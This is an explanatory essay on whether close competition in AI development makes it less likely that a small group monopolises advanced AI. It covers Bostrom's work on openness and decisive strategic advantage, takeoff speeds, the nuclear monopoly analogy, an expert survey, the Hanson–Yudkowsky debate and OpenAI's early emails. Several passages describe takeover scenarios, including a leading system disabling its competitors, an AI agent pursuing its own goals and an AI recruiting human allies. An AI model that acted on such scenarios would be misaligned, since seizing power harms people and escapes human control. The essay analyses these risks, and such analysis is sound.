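# Competitive AI races and the chance that a small group monopolises the benefits of advanced AI

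## What the claim says

Companies and governments in several countries are competing to build advanced artificial intelligence, meaning systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Whoever succeeds first may gain a great deal of wealth and power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that a closer race makes it less likely that one developer becomes powerful enough to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. He called this effect "attractive" in his conclusions.

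The claim has two parts. The first is that close competition makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. The second is a value judgement that this is good, because the benefits will then probably reach more people. Someone could accept the first part and reject the second if, for example, they expected a generous monopolist to share more than a few quarrelling competitors would.

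Bostrom claimed only that a close race makes monopoly less likely and a wide distribution of the benefits more likely. He weighed this attraction against harms to safety and global coordination, and thought the balance looked negative from the standpoint of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects). He was writing about openness, the practice of publishing the algorithms, source code and scientific ideas behind AI systems, which he expected to make the race closer. The claim also applies to races that become close for other reasons, such as rivals hiring each other's staff or buying the same chips.

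He divided the long-term difficulties of advanced AI into two problems. The control problem is how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and the political problem is how to ensure that the people whom AI empowers use it for the common good. If a tyrant had a perfectly obedient system, the control problem would be solved but the political problem would not. Monopoly over the benefits is part of the political problem.

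### Close races and crowded races

The frontrunner's lead is the time its nearest rival needs to match the frontrunner's current capability. A race is close when the lead is short, as when two laboratories release comparable systems within weeks of each other.

The number of competitors in a race is separate from how close the race is. If ten laboratories compete and one is two years ahead of its nearest follower, the leader has two years in which nobody can match what it does. The eight laboratories further back do not shorten that period. If only two laboratories compete and they are level, neither has such a period, although the two together might still shut out the rest of the world.

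A short lead and a large field are easy to confuse because openness tends to produce both. Bostrom reasoned that if every developer has the same algorithms, only unequal access to computing power and data still separates them, so the gaps narrow and more developers come near the state of the art. He argued that a frontrunner with a short lead cannot pause without losing its position to a competitor, while a large field makes it more likely that at least one team will go ahead without adequate safeguards and harder for all the teams to agree on restraint.

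The frontrunner also need not be a small group. Bostrom's example of a less competitive situation is a large coalition with a sizeable lead in technology or computing power. A long lead concentrates power in whoever holds it, whether that is one company's board or an alliance of many countries.

### From a lead to domination

The value of a lead depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, which may last days or decades. In a takeoff of days, a system might equal a competent engineer on Monday and outperform every research institute in the world by Friday. A six-month lead would be many times longer than that takeoff, but only a small fraction of one that lasted twenty years.

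At the extreme, a lead becomes what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) called a decisive strategic advantage. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group thread on the book, one participant gave the definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". His example was the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in each of which a few hundred men with better technology defeated a state of millions. Other participants objected that disease had contributed heavily to the defeats and that many local rebels had joined the Spaniards. A later commenter answered that an AI system could find human allies in the same way.

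The group also argued over the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. One participant thought that the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities early. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. These are amateur readings of history and settle little about AI. But KatjaGrace remarked that even if the United States had come to dominate this way, any small group involved would have found it hard to do the same. This bears directly on monopoly, because a country can gain superiority over others without a few people inside it gaining that superiority for themselves.

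If nobody gains such an advantage, the result may be a multipolar outcome, in which several independent actors hold advanced AI and none dominates. An example would be three states with AI systems of similar strength, none able to coerce the other two.

### Three degrees of monopoly

Here, a small group monopolises the benefits of advanced AI if it gains enough power from the technology to decide who else shares in them. People also use the word for much weaker positions, so this section distinguishes three degrees of monopoly.

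The mildest form of monopoly is taking most of the profits. A company can do this without any exclusive technology. Bostrom noted that a firm may give its software away and still earn from consulting and technical support, because it owns something that the free product makes more valuable. An AI company whose rivals could match its systems within weeks might collect most of the industry's earnings because it has the customers. It would still pay taxes and obey laws that others write.

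A laboratory has more power if it is the only one with the strongest systems. If it keeps its best system for its own use and nobody else can build an equal, it decides who may benefit from that system and on what terms. A short lead limits this power almost by definition, since sole possession ends when the follower catches up. A government could also regulate the laboratory or seize it.

The highest degree of monopoly is control over the long-run future, where no one outside the group can overrule it and its wishes determine what happens to the world. Bostrom mainly meant this degree. He discussed monopoly under a heading about a small group "capturing the future", and he thought the advantage of preventing it was that many people's preferences would have a chance to count.

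Evidence about one degree of monopolisation is poor evidence about another. A company can make enormous profits without being close to ruling anybody, and the danger of domination could remain even if profits were thin across the whole industry. A government with the only superintelligent system might even reach the highest degree without making any profit, if it gave the products away but kept the power.

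### Who wins, who is shut out and who gains

Arguments about the race often fail to separate who wins it, whether the winner can exclude others, and who receives the gains. The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. A company may reach a milestone first but exclude nobody, because five others reach it within the quarter. A coalition of democracies might win, keep every other country from building comparable systems, and still share the proceeds with the whole world. Or four companies might stay level for decades while their shareholders keep nearly all the gains.

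Bostrom claimed that a close race makes it harder for the leader, whoever it is, to exclude others. He then offered this as a reason to expect the gains to be shared more widely. This second step is weaker, because one actor's failure to keep everything does not by itself benefit people outside the race. Something else has to spread the gains to them, such as falling prices, taxation or a promise to share.

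The claim does not cover who wins. Bostrom treated that question separately and found that openness could shift the outcome in either direction. If computing power is the bottleneck, influence over the outcome would tend to follow existing wealth and political power, because money buys computers. If the bottleneck is a last algorithmic insight, a small and previously obscure group might supply it.

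### A singleton may serve many people

Bostrom's concern about monopoly did not lead him to conclude that power should stay divided, for a reason that rests on his earlier concept of a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would both be singletons. A moral code that everybody followed and enforced would also be one, if it coordinated behaviour well enough. A singleton may contain a great variety of independent people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does now.

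All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. Whom they serve is a further question, and so is who benefits in a world without one:

| | Gains reach many people | Gains stay with a few |
|---|---|---|
| One agency at the top (singleton) | A democratic world republic that shares the proceeds of AI | A dictatorship of the people who own the winning system |
| Several independent powers (multipolar) | Rival states of similar strength, each paying its citizens a share | Rival companies of similar strength whose owners keep nearly everything |

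A closer race lowers the probability of both kinds of singleton. Bostrom welcomed the smaller chance of capture by a few, but said the smaller chance of a singleton might be catastrophic. He worried that some future technology will favour attack over defence. For example, engineering a microorganism able to wreck the natural environment might become cheap while protection stays expensive. He expected that, with many independent powers, somebody would eventually release it by accident, in blackmail or in war. He also worried about digital minds. Independent owners would have strong incentives to copy them until each one earned only what it cost to run, and nobody would be in a position to protect the minds' welfare.

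In 2005 Bostrom also listed avoiding extreme inequality among the advantages of a singleton. He described a case where one state, elite group or individual gains a decisive technological advantage and appropriates enormous resources. The privileged group might itself become a singleton, but a singleton that the world had set up beforehand could have distributed the benefits more equitably. On this view, global coordination is a second protection against monopoly, and a close race makes that coordination harder to achieve.

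He acknowledged that a bad singleton might last for ever if its surveillance were good enough. When a single state adopts ruinous policies, others overtake it, people emigrate, and flourishing neighbours serve as a model for reform. A singleton would have no neighbours to provide these checks. A person can consistently oppose capture by a few and want global coordination, but must therefore explain what would keep the coordinating agency in the hands of the many.

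### How specialists rate the danger

The fear behind the claim is common among people who work on AI risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about this risk and 23 others. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

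Experts assessed a risk called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". The definition they saw described AI concentrating power and resources within certain groups, especially those with access to powerful systems, leading to inequitable distribution and more inequality. Experts rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, and 80 rated this one. Each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy.

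| Measure | Power centralisation | Competitive dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity, out of 5 | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, existing practices | 18.0% | 16.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 12.1–24.8% | 12.0–21.6% |
| The same chance with pragmatic mitigations | 11% | 7% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth of the 24 risks by mean severity, though the top scores are so close that the order means little. When the whole panel picked the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. It was also one of five risks whose estimated probability of a catastrophic outcome stayed above 10% when the experts assumed that companies and governments would make cost-effective efforts to reduce harm. One expert said this was because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

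The 18% is not an estimate of the chance that someone will monopolise advanced AI by 2030, because the definition combines the concentration of power with the distribution of gains, and the scale puts a large financial loss in the same class as permanent authoritarian rule. The experts' written reasons were just as varied. One pointed to the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 index of large American firms, which is evidence about profits and market value. Another feared that the biggest AI companies would also supply governments with data for surveillance, which is much closer to political domination. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, and caution that specialists who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry more than their peers. Of the participants whose region they recorded, 79% came from Europe or North America.

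The study used "competitive dynamics", in the table's last column, to mean a race in which developers or states rush to deploy AI systems and so become more likely to release unsafe ones. The experts rated this race about as severe a danger as the concentration of power, which Bostrom argues a close race makes less likely. Saeri and colleagues did not ask them whether an increase in one would reduce the other.

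## 2014: how the length of a lead bears on the power to dominate

The idea that a close race protects against monopoly rests on reasoning in chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether one project could get far enough ahead of all the others to dictate the future. His first answer compares the lag between the leading project and its nearest follower with the length of the takeoff.

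### Fast, medium and slow takeoffs

Bostrom counted a takeoff as complete once a machine far exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a medium one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thought the first project to go through a fast takeoff would almost certainly finish before a second began. Several projects would very probably go through a slow takeoff at the same time, with none ever far ahead. Either outcome was possible in a medium takeoff.

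The speed also affects how others can respond to the leader. Over decades, governments could negotiate treaties and citizens could organise. Over months, a government that noticed the project could nationalise it or shut it down, though a covert project might escape notice. Over hours, only earlier preparations would help.

Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff more likely than a slow one. He reasoned from a schematic equation:

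rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. He expected the effort to grow, first because a promising project attracts money and staff, and later because the system passes a "crossover" after which it does most of the work of improving itself. Recalcitrance might meanwhile fall, because the owners could run many more copies on existing computers and the system could absorb the contents of the internet.

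In *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's thread on the chapter about takeoff speed, one participant called this case weak, arguing that spare hardware and unread text give a boost only once and that developers had probably used up both already. Language models have since learned from much of the public internet, which supports the point about text. If both are used up, the case depends mainly on how much a system can contribute to its own improvement.

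### Lags in earlier technology races

To estimate how far apart rival AI projects might be, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
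| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The average lag is about 26 months, but the lags fall into two clusters, one of a few months and one of three to five years. All six are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. The lags also depend on what counts as the same achievement. For example, the Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in 1953, and counting that test as the first Soviet fusion bomb gives a lag of less than a year.

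These were large engineering projects, and AI may be different. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) broke the making of the atomic bomb into steps, such as obtaining uranium, running a reactor and separating the plutonium, and graded each by how hard it was for the major powers. The top grade was for tasks that took the largest industrial project ever undertaken. An AI project needs computers, but its result is software, which a thief could carry away on a portable drive. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer parallel. British government cryptographers had known two central ideas of public-key cryptography since the early 1970s. Academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978, unaware that the government cryptographers had a lead of several years.

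The lag between leaders and followers has shortened over history. Chinese producers kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, whereas the Soviet Union built a fission bomb four years after the United States. Followers copy, spy and learn from the fact that something is possible. But Bostrom doubted that copying always becomes a stronger check on the leader as the lead grows, because a laboratory that is far behind may lack the knowledge or equipment to use the leader's discoveries. A project run largely by AI would also have fewer employees whom a rival could hire or bribe.

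Bostrom expected the average gap between projects to have a lower limit, because some projects will always have better staff or happen on better ideas. Adding competitors reduces the gap only slowly. If finishing times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one year, the expected gap between first and second is about 14 months with two projects, 6 months with ten and 4 months with a hundred. He doubted that there would be more than a handful of serious contenders anyway.

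He thought that a rival might need many months to switch to a better approach, even while watching the leader closely. A participant in KatjaGrace's reading group objected that a rival with the leader's code could just run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own method was losing, and that the code might be suited to different computers from the rival's.

### Why rivals can take off together and still finish far apart

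Two projects may be in takeoff at the same time and still end up with very unequal power. Bostrom imagined a one-year takeoff in which the leader starts six months before the follower. The first nine months take a system from human level to the crossover, and the last three take it to strong superintelligence. When the leader reaches strong superintelligence, the follower is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom concluded that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage and could use it to disable its competitors.

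*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an online essay, describes a very rapid takeoff as Bostrom's major argument for a decisive advantage. His example doesn't require one that fast, since the takeoff lasts a year, but it does require progress to accelerate sharply near the end.

In Bostrom's simple growth model, a constant lead in time becomes a growing lead in capability. A system's capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover, while people do most of the work of improving it. After that, the system's own efforts speed up its growth, and the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Suppose two projects follow this curve, always six months apart, and share nothing. When the leader reaches the crossover, its system is 1.26 times as capable as the follower's. The ratio rises to 2.3 a year after the crossover and to about 8 after 17 months. The model predicts infinite capability at 18 months,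 so its later values are not realistic, and Bostrom offered it only as an illustration. Real followers also copy the leader. Even so, AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* later sketched how one project might get 0.3 to 3 years ahead in a gradual takeoff.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only nuclear power for 49 months and did not come to dominate the world. Bostrom thought it may have had a decisive military advantage during that time, or been able to get one. He described two ways it could have made the monopoly permanent.

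The United States could have used force to keep its nuclear monopoly, by building up its arsenal and threatening to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell seems to have favoured such threats for a few years, and the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly wanted to attack at once. The United States could also have bargained peacefully for an international authority with sole control of the bomb. It proposed a version of this in 1946, the Baruch Plan, under which it would have given up its monopoly to a United Nations agency and the permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union.

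It is hard to know whether the violent way would have worked. The United States had few bombs in the first year and no long-range missiles, and the reading group could not agree on whether strikes on Soviet cities would have been enough. The United States would have spent part of its 49-month monopoly making more bombs while Soviet scientists worked on their own bomb, so the usable part of its lead was shorter than 49 months.

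American leaders also had strong reasons not to try. Bostrom called the moral, economic, political and human damage from conquest by nuclear war almost unthinkably large. He added that governments rarely stake everything on a gamble, and that people often refuse to do certain things whatever the reward. People who consider seizing power also have reason to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can disenfranchise the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can later do the same to the remaining twenty-five, so each of the hundred has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. The American scientists answered to the army, the army to the government and the government to voters, who made up about a tenth of the world's adults, whereas a company's board answers to far fewer people.

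The outcome could mean either that domination was impossible or that no one was willing to try, and one case cannot show which. It is evidence against the assumption that sole possession of a terrible weapon is enough to lead to domination. Bostrom expected these restraints to be weaker in a future power with superintelligence. A state that could disarm every other state without killing anyone would have much less reason to hold back, and a single AI agent pursuing its own goals would have no fellow conspirators to fear.

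Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, raised further doubts about the ability to dominate. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to achieve its political aims. On North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, a few dozen to a few hundred people with stone-age tools have driven off every attempt at contact, though Mateusz concedes that outsiders have had little to gain there. These cases show that a very large advantage may not let a state impose its values without doing unacceptable moral harm. A monopolist of AI might aim only to stop rivals from building equal systems, which does not require governing other populations. It might also accept harm that a democracy would not.

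### The lead and the time needed to use it

Bostrom did not write his argument as a formula about probability, but it fits a short one:

P(monopoly) = P(L > T) × P(the leader uses its advantage, given that L > T)

A leader can achieve dominance only if its lead lasts longer than the time it needs to do so, including the time to improve the system, build whatever its plan requires and stop the followers. In the nuclear case, the lead was 49 months and no monopoly of power followed, so either the leader needed more time than that or it chose not to act.

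The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. They are based on an exponential distribution for L with a mean of m months, which means the follower has a constant chance of catching up each month. The probability that L exceeds T is then exp(−T/m), or exp(−6/m) when T is six months.

| Time needed, T | Mean lead of 24 months | Mean lead of 6 months | Mean lead of 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
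| Half a month | 98% | 92% | 78% |
| 6 months | 78% | 37% | 5% |
| 10 years | 0.7% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

When T is six months, shortening the mean lead from two years to two months cuts the chance that the leader has enough time from 78% to 5%. When T is ten years, the leader rarely has enough time even with a mean lead of two years, so shortening it makes almost no difference. The effect is also much smaller when T is half a month, because even a mean lead of two months gives the leader a 78% chance of having enough time. The chance depends only on the ratio of T to the mean lead.

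The exponential distribution is a convenient assumption. With a mean of 26 months, it would put 79% of leads above six months, but only three of Bostrom's six historical lags were that long. Six cases are too few to support or reject the distribution.

The table leaves out the second factor, the leader's willingness to act. If only half of the leaders with enough time would use it, every figure halves. A closer race could also make the leader more willing to act, which might remove some of the protection that a short lead gives. A leader who expects a rival within weeks has more reason to act immediately than one with two safe years, and von Neumann's reported impatience for an attack followed the same logic.

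### When a photo finish still produces a monopoly

The argument's main limit appears when T, the time a leader needs to secure its position, is very short. If T is two weeks, a race won by a month still ends in monopoly. A closer race might have had a different winner, but that winner could still have taken everything. Two evenly matched laboratories would each have about an even chance of becoming the monopolist, and whether that is an improvement depends on what each would do with the power.

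If chance and talent usually keep rivals at least a few months apart, publishing every algorithm may not shorten the lead to two weeks. Policies that make the race closer would then reduce safety and do little to prevent monopoly.

Some later authors expect AI to shorten T greatly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, claims that superintelligence could quickly make decades of military progress, and cites the Gulf War as an example of how decisive a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can be.

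But faster research shortens only part of T, because factories and weapons still take time to build. Bostrom expected growth that depends on physical construction to take longer than growth in software. The fastest routes to dominance, such as breaking into rivals' computers or persuading their leaders and citizens, would avoid construction. If those routes work, T could be weeks. If dominance requires a new army, T is probably much longer, and a close race offers real protection.

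### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the case against domination by one project

The best-known objections are older than the book. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the matter on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records. "Foom" was their word for a very sudden takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and each invention makes others possible. Yudkowsky expected extremely fast change once researchers began to build human-like AI.

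Hanson restated his position in 2014 when he reviewed Bostrom's book. He accepted that machines might eventually outdo people at nearly everything and that the whole economy might then grow much faster. He rejected the idea that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go within weeks from weaker than a single person to stronger than everyone. In his view, intelligence means being good at many mental tasks, each of which depends on many separate skills, so improving any single part would not improve everything. He compared the idea to a medieval blacksmith who invents industry alone and then orders the town to bow to it. In a passage that KatjaGrace quoted, he recalled that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice of a system's overall design "make a huge difference, relative to other reasonable architecture choices".

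Hanson's central point was that better software may help people write still better software, but the leader does not pull further ahead if everyone benefits about equally. A project could keep its improvements secret, but it would then give up the income from selling them. Hanson expected most developers to sell.

Yudkowsky's answer was recursive self-improvement. An AI system that improves itself also gets better at making improvements, so later ones come faster. If most of this gain stays inside one project, the rest of the world does not speed up with it. A contributor to *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* illustrated this with a hypothetical potion that makes a company's employees work ten times faster. The contributor thought the company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or the company sold it to a rival. In effect, Yudkowsky expected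 the potion to stay with one company, while Hanson expected it to spread.

In a guest note to KatjaGrace's thread, the AI researcher Paul Christiano quantified the objection, estimating that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant replied that the team could overpower the world's armies, or steal, without outproducing the world. Christiano answered that a thousandfold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that other people were more likely to confiscate a very rich firm's assets than to let it steal theirs. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would give a decisive advantage, particularly if they took most of the world by surprise.

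The dispute remains unsettled. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the two men's predictions, one commenter proposed postponing judgement on most of the questions. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that AI in the 2010s advanced faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. Hanson suggested in 2014 that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, a timeline that also looks far too slow.

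## 2015–2017: OpenAI's founding and Bostrom's analysis of openness

In December 2015 a group of technology investors and researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory. To stop any single company from monopolising advanced AI, they planned to develop it themselves and give the results away. A rival with a long lead would then have fewer advances that others lacked. Bostrom wrote his paper on openness while this plan was new, and cited OpenAI as a project that aimed to prevent monopoly.

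### The founders' stated reasons

OpenAI's two co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. Both discussed OpenAI with the journalist Steven Levy. OpenAI vowed to make its results public and its patents royalty-free, according to the opening of Levy's article, which pbokelly (2015) reproduced in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers*. The founders wrote on their website that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", which MIT Technology Review quoted at the launch in *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

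Musk told Levy that having many AIs was probably better than having a small number. He thought the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, because then no person or small set of people could have "AI superpower". Altman wanted AI that was freely available to everyone instead of "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He promised that anyone could use what OpenAI developed, and that people who adapted it would not have to share their changes.

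Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and that together they contain the few who are not. He expected many AI systems to restrain an occasional bad actor in the same way, whereas nothing could counteract a villain who had the only powerful system.

OpenAI's founders expected that distributing AI widely would prevent anyone from holding exclusive power, and that the many systems would keep one another in check. Bostrom agreed that openness makes monopoly less likely, but doubted that having many systems would make them easier to control.

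### The fear of Google DeepMind

The founders were thinking of Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was competing with Musk for researchers. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk later recalled imagining OpenAI as an open-source counterweight to Google's power in AI. He had persuaded the researcher Ilya Sutskever to leave Google for OpenAI while Hassabis tried to keep him.

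Emails from the time support this account. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and others that OpenAI published. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.

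In June Altman described the aim as individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". But he also proposed that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would use the technology for the good of the world and decide what that required whenever it was unclear. If the project had got far ahead of all others, the five would have had a monopoly over its benefits, because even if they were generous, they would have chosen who received them.

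On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress. He said DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and authorised higher offers to recruits. The emails show how strongly the founders feared DeepMind, but are little evidence of what Hassabis intended.

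### Early objections

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published a long objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagines far-sighted people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise atomic weapons. They discover a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car, but that destroys half the planet if the builder makes a mistake. To prevent the monopoly, they send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

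The parable assumes that AI will pass quickly from well below human ability to far above it, and that it will be very hard to control without careful preparation. Alexander argued that, in that case, publishing everything lets the most careless developer determine how fast AI is developed. He accepted that openness could stop a sole owner from gaining too much power if AI instead advanced slowly and was easy to control.

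He then argued that the risk of a dangerous monopoly gave OpenAI no good reason to publish its research, whether takeoff was slow or fast. In a slow takeoff, governments would notice a company becoming too powerful and would regulate it or break it up. Microsoft had once looked like a permanent monopolist, until Apple and Google overtook it. A company could overpower a government only if its AI advanced too fast for officials to respond. But if AI advanced that fast and still obeyed its users, a villain could use OpenAI's published research to overpower a government too.

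This argument leaves out some cases between the two. In Bostrom's medium takeoff, which lasts months or years, a government might notice the leading company and still act too late or too weakly. A company could also win officials over instead of defeating them. Microsoft's decline shows that a commercial monopoly may be temporary, but it is weak evidence about a company that controls something much more powerful than an operating system.

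Alexander's comparison of the harms is harder to answer. He preferred constitutional government to rule by Google's co-founder Larry Page, but thought the difference mattered far less than human extinction. Someone who agrees would favour openness only if they believed it prevents a great deal of tyranny or adds very little risk of extinction. The two harms might seem closer in size to someone who thinks a tyranny could last for ever.

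The founders read the essay. In January 2016 an acquaintance whose name is redacted sent Musk the link and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever replied within an hour. He accepted that in a very fast takeoff, publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe system. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to success. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered his message with "Yup".

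Within a month of the launch, OpenAI's leaders had thus distinguished sharing the science from sharing the benefits. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a similar answer for *Wired* that said OpenAI might hold back a dangerous technology but would give away "all the benefits of all of our research". He did not explain how people without the technology would receive its benefits.

Specialists in AI safety disagreed about openness too. In *Clopen AI*, an opinion essay for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) reported that many feared one company would determine the values of advanced AI, while many others feared what people would do with a system that anyone could copy. She thought complete secrecy and complete openness were both bad. Papers and data seemed safer to her to share than code, because readers often have trouble reproducing a paper's results.

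One of Krakovna's proposals was that a developer could publish the code that specifies a system's objective but withhold the code that achieves it, so that rivals would not get the whole system. Outsiders could then check whose interests the system serves, which would help guard against a small group capturing its benefits. Bostrom similarly welcomed openness about a project's values, goals and governance.

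### How openness shortens the lead

In a paper he was already circulating in 2016, Bostrom explains why publication should narrow the gaps between competing AI developers. Once developers share their ideas and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so none is likely to get far enough ahead to keep the benefits to itself.

Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that makes its system far more capable. Its rivals may need eighteen months to discover something equivalent if it keeps the method secret, but only two months to reproduce the work if it publishes. The laboratory still benefits from being first if it publishes, but for a much shorter time.

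In a January 2017 talk, Bostrom put rough numbers on this effect. His slides, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, give a gap between the leader and its nearest follower of a couple of years with little openness, a few months with a lot, and zero with maximal openness. He put question marks after the first two guesses.

Such a change could greatly affect whether the leader has time to secure its position. If the follower has the same chance of catching up in each month that it remains behind, a leader that needs six months has enough time in 78% of cases when the mean lead is two years, but in only 14% when it is three months. A leader that needed only two weeks would still have enough time in about 85% of cases with a three-month mean lead.

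A laboratory that invents a method and publishes it in the ordinary way still has it before anyone else and is usually better at using it. Bostrom noted that copying takes time and effort, so the originator may have a period of effective monopoly even without secrecy or patents. This lead would disappear only under conditions that no laboratory has accepted. Bostrom's example of greater openness was a laboratory with cameras and microphones always on, so that outsiders could follow research as it happened.

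OpenAI's openness also changed less than its publicity might suggest. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu already presented their work at conferences and often released code. Allowing this was in their employers' interest, since good researchers want to build a reputation. Bostrom therefore expected one more open laboratory to do little to spread existing techniques. He added that if advanced AI was still far off, anything published in 2016 would probably have spread by the final stage of the race anyway. In that case, early openness would do little to narrow the gap between competitors at the end, and so little to prevent a monopoly.

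A general rule requiring openness could affect the race differently from one laboratory's choice to publish. Companies invest partly because they hope to profit from exclusive ideas, and removing that hope might reduce investment. But laboratories would also waste less effort on duplicate work and patent disputes. Bostrom found the economic research on this inconclusive, so it remains uncertain whether compulsory openness would attract more serious competitors or drive some away.

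### Equal algorithms favour those who own computers

Bostrom expected openness to tie influence over the future more closely to existing wealth and political power, because if every developer has the same algorithms, the one with the most computing power has an advantage. Governments can also control computers to some extent, whereas a breakthrough in algorithms is less predictable and may come from a few people in one place.

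Bostrom did not think openness made monopoly more likely. Many companies and countries own computers, so buying most of the world's supply would be difficult. He thought a single corporation was more likely to gain a comparable advantage from a secret algorithm. Openness would reduce this danger but give more influence to those who were already rich. Someone who trusts existing governments and elites more than an unknown laboratory could welcome that.

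OpenAI's leaders changed their minds about how much computing power mattered. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked powerful ideas from top people, and that large computer clusters were worth having but less important. By June 2017 he thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. A large cluster had once let a company run more experiments at the same time, but not bigger ones, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors in one experiment. Sutskever estimated that a competitive laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before.

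In July he compared how many graphics processors, the chips researchers use to train AI systems, the laboratories had. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's research groups, had around 100,000 and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000.

Publishing could therefore help the company that OpenAI had set out to restrain. Sutskever reported that month that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, wrote to Musk that anyone can quickly reproduce a published advance, but only a company with large resources can use it at scale. He added that a laboratory that kept publishing but could not seriously compete with Google might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free.

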